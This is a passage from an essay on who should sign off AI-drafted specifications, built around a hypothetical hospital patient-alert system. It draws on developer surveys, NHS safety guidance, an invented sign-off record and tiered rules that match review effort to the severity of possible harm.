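All of this assumes the signer should be human. Ghanem argues that authority over the specification has to stay with people, because a test, a proof or a second AI model can only compare work with a stated property, and somebody has to choose that property. That choice belongs to the person or organisation of people the system is for. In his framework, when a specification or an acceptance criterion changes, a "machine may draft, not decide".

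He also writes that only the owner of a requirement can settle whether it contains an error. That is too strong if it means nobody else can notice an error, since a model's list of ways an alert might fail could well include a loose sensor.

Developers mostly want to keep the same decisions for themselves. Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Do?*, drew up 35 guidelines from the answers of 860 Microsoft developers. A year later, they asked 258 other developers, at Microsoft, GitHub and the drug company Pfizer, to rate the guidelines. One guideline would prohibit AI from making or finalising consequential design and planning decisions, including by inferring requirements nobody has stated. Of the developers who gave a definite answer, 92% found it relevant to their work and 84% wanted to adopt it. More, 98%, wanted AI to ask for clarification when context is missing.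 A few disagreed with the prohibition, including one who thought AI could make logistical decisions "much better".

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked 171 users of coding agents who should do various tasks. These are the shares who answered "the human alone" or "mainly the human":

- 86% for the final judgement that a change is ready to ship;
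- 83% for deciding what a task must achieve to be acceptable;
- 73% for defining what counts as evidence that a change works;
- 54% for developing and criticising ideas in a specification or plan.

So these developers are more willing to share the drafting than the decision. The researchers recruited through their own networks and LinkedIn groups, and most respondents worked in Germany, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The preferences may also change, since 36% of agent users said they trusted their AI tools more than themselves for many tasks, and trust rose with use.

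Those developers might be right to trust the tools more. Suppose a model and a signer disagree about 100 clauses, and the model is right about 80 of them. If the signer always prevails, the document ends up with 80 mistakes instead of 20. The experiments on checking AI drafts make such a gap plausible, and patients would be harmed because the signer had the final say.

I think this objection holds for some clauses but not others. How often sensors come loose and whether a scoring rule would catch a given patient are questions of fact. If a model has proved better at answering such questions, the signer should need a good reason to overrule it. The signer could even adopt a standing policy of accepting the model's arithmetic, and be accountable for that policy.

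Someone has to decide how many false alarms a night are acceptable to catch one more patient. A model might predict what the nurses and patients would choose, perhaps better than their manager could, but someone still has to ask them, just as a surgeon has to ask for consent even when she knows exactly what the patient would agree to.

The law is another reason to have a human signer. Ghanem notes that current governance rules assign responsibility to people and organisations, though he accepts that a country could choose otherwise. England and Wales have not done so, and Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality there. A forum can question a model but can't impose a fine or a career-ending penalty on it.

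A signer who can't follow the model's reasoning is still a problem, and is in much the same position as the chief engineer who sealed designs out of confidence in the staff. That signer should at least be able to show how the model performed on similar questions with known answers. A second model's agreement is weaker support than it looks, because models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, according to research Ghanem cites.

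If models keep improving, people will probably supervise the wording of specifications rather than decide it themselves. They should still decide what is needed and how much risk to accept, because better predictions don't give anyone the right to make those choices for others.

### Dividing the decisions at the hospital

Britain's official thinking on AI in hospitals is moving towards shared responsibility. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that when the medicines regulator's National Commission asked for evidence on the current rules, 73% of respondents disagreed that they were sufficient. It also reports that the commission later proposed a "shared-responsibility model" covering manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. The government has accepted all 44 of the commission's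 recommendations, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*.

Sharing responsibility without dividing it is how three organisations lost track of the Nimrod's hot duct. For the alert software, the hospital and its supplier could divide the decisions like this:

- The hospital owns the need. Its deputy chief nurse decides that a nurse must learn of a deterioration in time to act, and how soon that is.
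- The supplier owns the specification. Its clinical safety officer answers for the scoring rule, for what the program does with a blank reading, and for listing every assumption about the ward. The hospital has to confirm those assumptions, because the supplier can't see the ward at night.
- The hospital owns the acceptance threshold. The supplier can propose tests, but if it also chose the pass mark, it would be marking its own work.
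- The hospital accepts the residual risk, meaning the risk left after all the precautions, so far as the supplier has disclosed it. The supplier keeps any risk that it knew about, or should have found, and didn't disclose.

Disclosure is therefore important. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a supplier's safety documents to give the hospital enough information to assess the risks. The supplier's hazard log must track each hazard from detection to monitoring and show when entries changed.

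### The sign-off record

The two signers then complete a record. This one uses invented names and figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Alert software specification, version 1.0, 14 May |
| Use covered | One 30-bed ward, one make of finger sensor |
| Supplier's signer | M. Okafor, clinical safety officer, for the specification |
| Hospital's signer | J. Lindqvist, deputy chief nurse, for the need, the threshold and the residual risk |
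| Power to refuse | Either signer can stop the launch |
| Time spent checking | Okafor 14 hours, Lindqvist five |
| Sources | Notes from three ward meetings, and a list of possible failures that two night nurses wrote before seeing the draft |
| Residual risk | A slipped sensor may keep sending a believable number. Nurses will check every sensor each four hours |
| Sign again if | The ward or sensor changes, or anyone alters the alert threshold or the missing-reading alarm |

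A second table covers the clauses:

| Clause | Who drafted it | How the signers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each abnormal reading | AI model | Okafor scored 30 patients' records by hand and compared the totals |
| Alert the nurses' station within one minute of the score reaching seven | AI model; Lindqvist chose seven | On last year's records, a threshold of seven caught 190 of 200 deteriorating patients, with four false alarms a night. Six caught 194, with eleven |
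| Sound a separate alarm after two minutes without a reading | Okafor, from the nurses' list | Staff removed a sensor 50 times in a trial, and the alarm sounded every time |
| Assumption: two nurses are on duty at night | AI model | Lindqvist checked three months of rotas and found six nights with one nurse. Alerts now also go to the ward upstairs |
| Acceptance test: flag at least 95% of deteriorating patients in last year's records | AI model; Lindqvist set the 95% | Okafor found that the draft test used only complete records, and added records with gaps |

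The record shows that lowering the threshold to six would have caught four more patients over the year but caused seven more false alarms every night. Lindqvist might have chosen wrongly, but an inquiry could see what the choice was and ask for the reasons. The record also shows that the evidence is limited, since 50 successes out of 50 are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. The four-hourly sensor checks are therefore useful for more than detecting slipped sensors.

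Some developers dislike labelling AI's work. In the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, 81% wanted to adopt the practice, a smaller share than for most of the general guidelines, and one developer feared it would invite the excuse "not my fault, AI wrote that!" In this record, the label helps Okafor decide where to look, but it can't serve as an excuse because Okafor signs for the specification no matter who drafted it.

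Health organisations already keep similar records. The safety report for the *Clinical Referral Information Standard* (2019) opens with its version history and the names of its reviewers. It dates the reviews by two clinical safety officers to 3 and 13 December 2018, but the final version to 8 January 2019. A reader can't tell whether either officer saw the final text, so each signatory should state which version they are signing.

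### Three versions of the missing readings

The original story had no such record, and nobody mentioned blank readings. If Okafor and Lindqvist had signed that specification, the supplier would answer for the omission because it owned the specification. Okafor couldn't blame the AI model, the meeting notes or the coding agent. The hospital would have the smaller task of explaining why it confirmed the assumptions about the ward without asking anyone who worked there at night. If its executives had given Lindqvist only until Friday to read 200 pages, they would have to explain that too.

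Now suppose the specification did include the two-minute alarm, but sensors slipped so often that nurses began ignoring it. Lindqvist asked for a 30-minute delay, Okafor warned in writing that a patient could deteriorate unseen, and Lindqvist accepted the risk and recorded why. A patient then deteriorates during the delay. The hospital is accountable because it knowingly chose the risk, though an inquiry might still find the choice reasonable, since the alarm wasn't protecting patients if nurses ignored it. The supplier has a good defence because Okafor warned the hospital. Its defence would be much weaker if it had agreed to remove the alarm altogether, which Okafor should have refused to do, just as an engineer should refuse a client who insists on unsafe plans.

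In another version, both people signed a sound specification and the software worked. Three months later, the supplier's coding agent rewrote part of the program, and blank readings stopped adding points. The supplier released the update without repeating the sensor tests. This is a building error, so the supplier is accountable, especially whoever approved the release. Lindqvist signed only the specification, which was correct. The hospital would share the blame only if it had agreed to accept updates without testing them.

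The nurse on duty isn't accountable in any of these versions, because no alarm sounded. An injured patient could still sue both organisations and leave them to dispute how much each should pay.

### Matching the effort to the harm

Suppose the hospital and supplier together spend 60 hours on these checks at £50 an hour, for a total of £3,000. If a missed deterioration would cause £1 million of harm, the checks only need to lower the chance of one by 0.3 percentage points to pay for themselves. Spending £3,000 to check a program that formats the staff newsletter would be a waste.

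The effort should therefore depend on how bad the worst plausible failure is and whether anyone could undo it in time. Ghanem lists five things to consider before letting a machine act alone, including the severity of a mistake and how easily an attacker could interfere, but gives most weight to reversibility, because it "converts an error into a cost". Applied to specifications, that suggests a rule like this:

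- If people can undo the failure before it does real harm, whoever asked for the work owns the specification, and the ordinary version history is record enough.
- If it could cost someone a job, a home or a lot of money, a named owner signs a one-page record, and a second person checks the most important clauses.
- If it could seriously injure or kill someone, the supplier and the customer each need a competent owner and a full record, and someone outside the project reviews it before use.
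- If it could kill many people, an outside body must also be able to withhold permission, as Britain's offshore regulator can.

NHS England consulted focus groups, which widely supported tiers of this kind, similar to those for medical devices. A supplier would have an incentive to put its product in too low a tier, or to split a dangerous system into parts that look harmless. The customer or a regulator should therefore confirm the tier and judge the system as a whole.

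Tiers also reduce box-ticking, since people who sign fewer documents can read them more carefully. Box-ticking can still happen, so Ghanem suggests looking for signs that a review is real. A reviewer who never overrules a machine that is known to make mistakes isn't reviewing. An organisation can also plant errors in a copy of a draft and count how many the reviewer finds. Someone who finds two out of ten shouldn't sign the real draft. A good score is less conclusive, because planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes. For large volumes of work, he expects properly checking a sample to catch more errors than approving every item, but he hasn't tested this yet.

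A small supplier will find the scheme harder than a large one will. It may have no clinician on staff, and the 14 hours Okafor spent would be a large part of somebody's week. Exempting it would be a mistake, because a loose sensor is just as dangerous whatever the size of the firm that wrote the software. It could share a clinical safety officer with other firms, reuse its record for clauses that haven't changed, and leave checks on the ward to the hospital. NHS England also plans better templates and training. Some small firms may still decide that patient-monitoring software isn't worth the trouble, but a hospital shouldn't buy such software from a firm that can't find £3,000 to check it.
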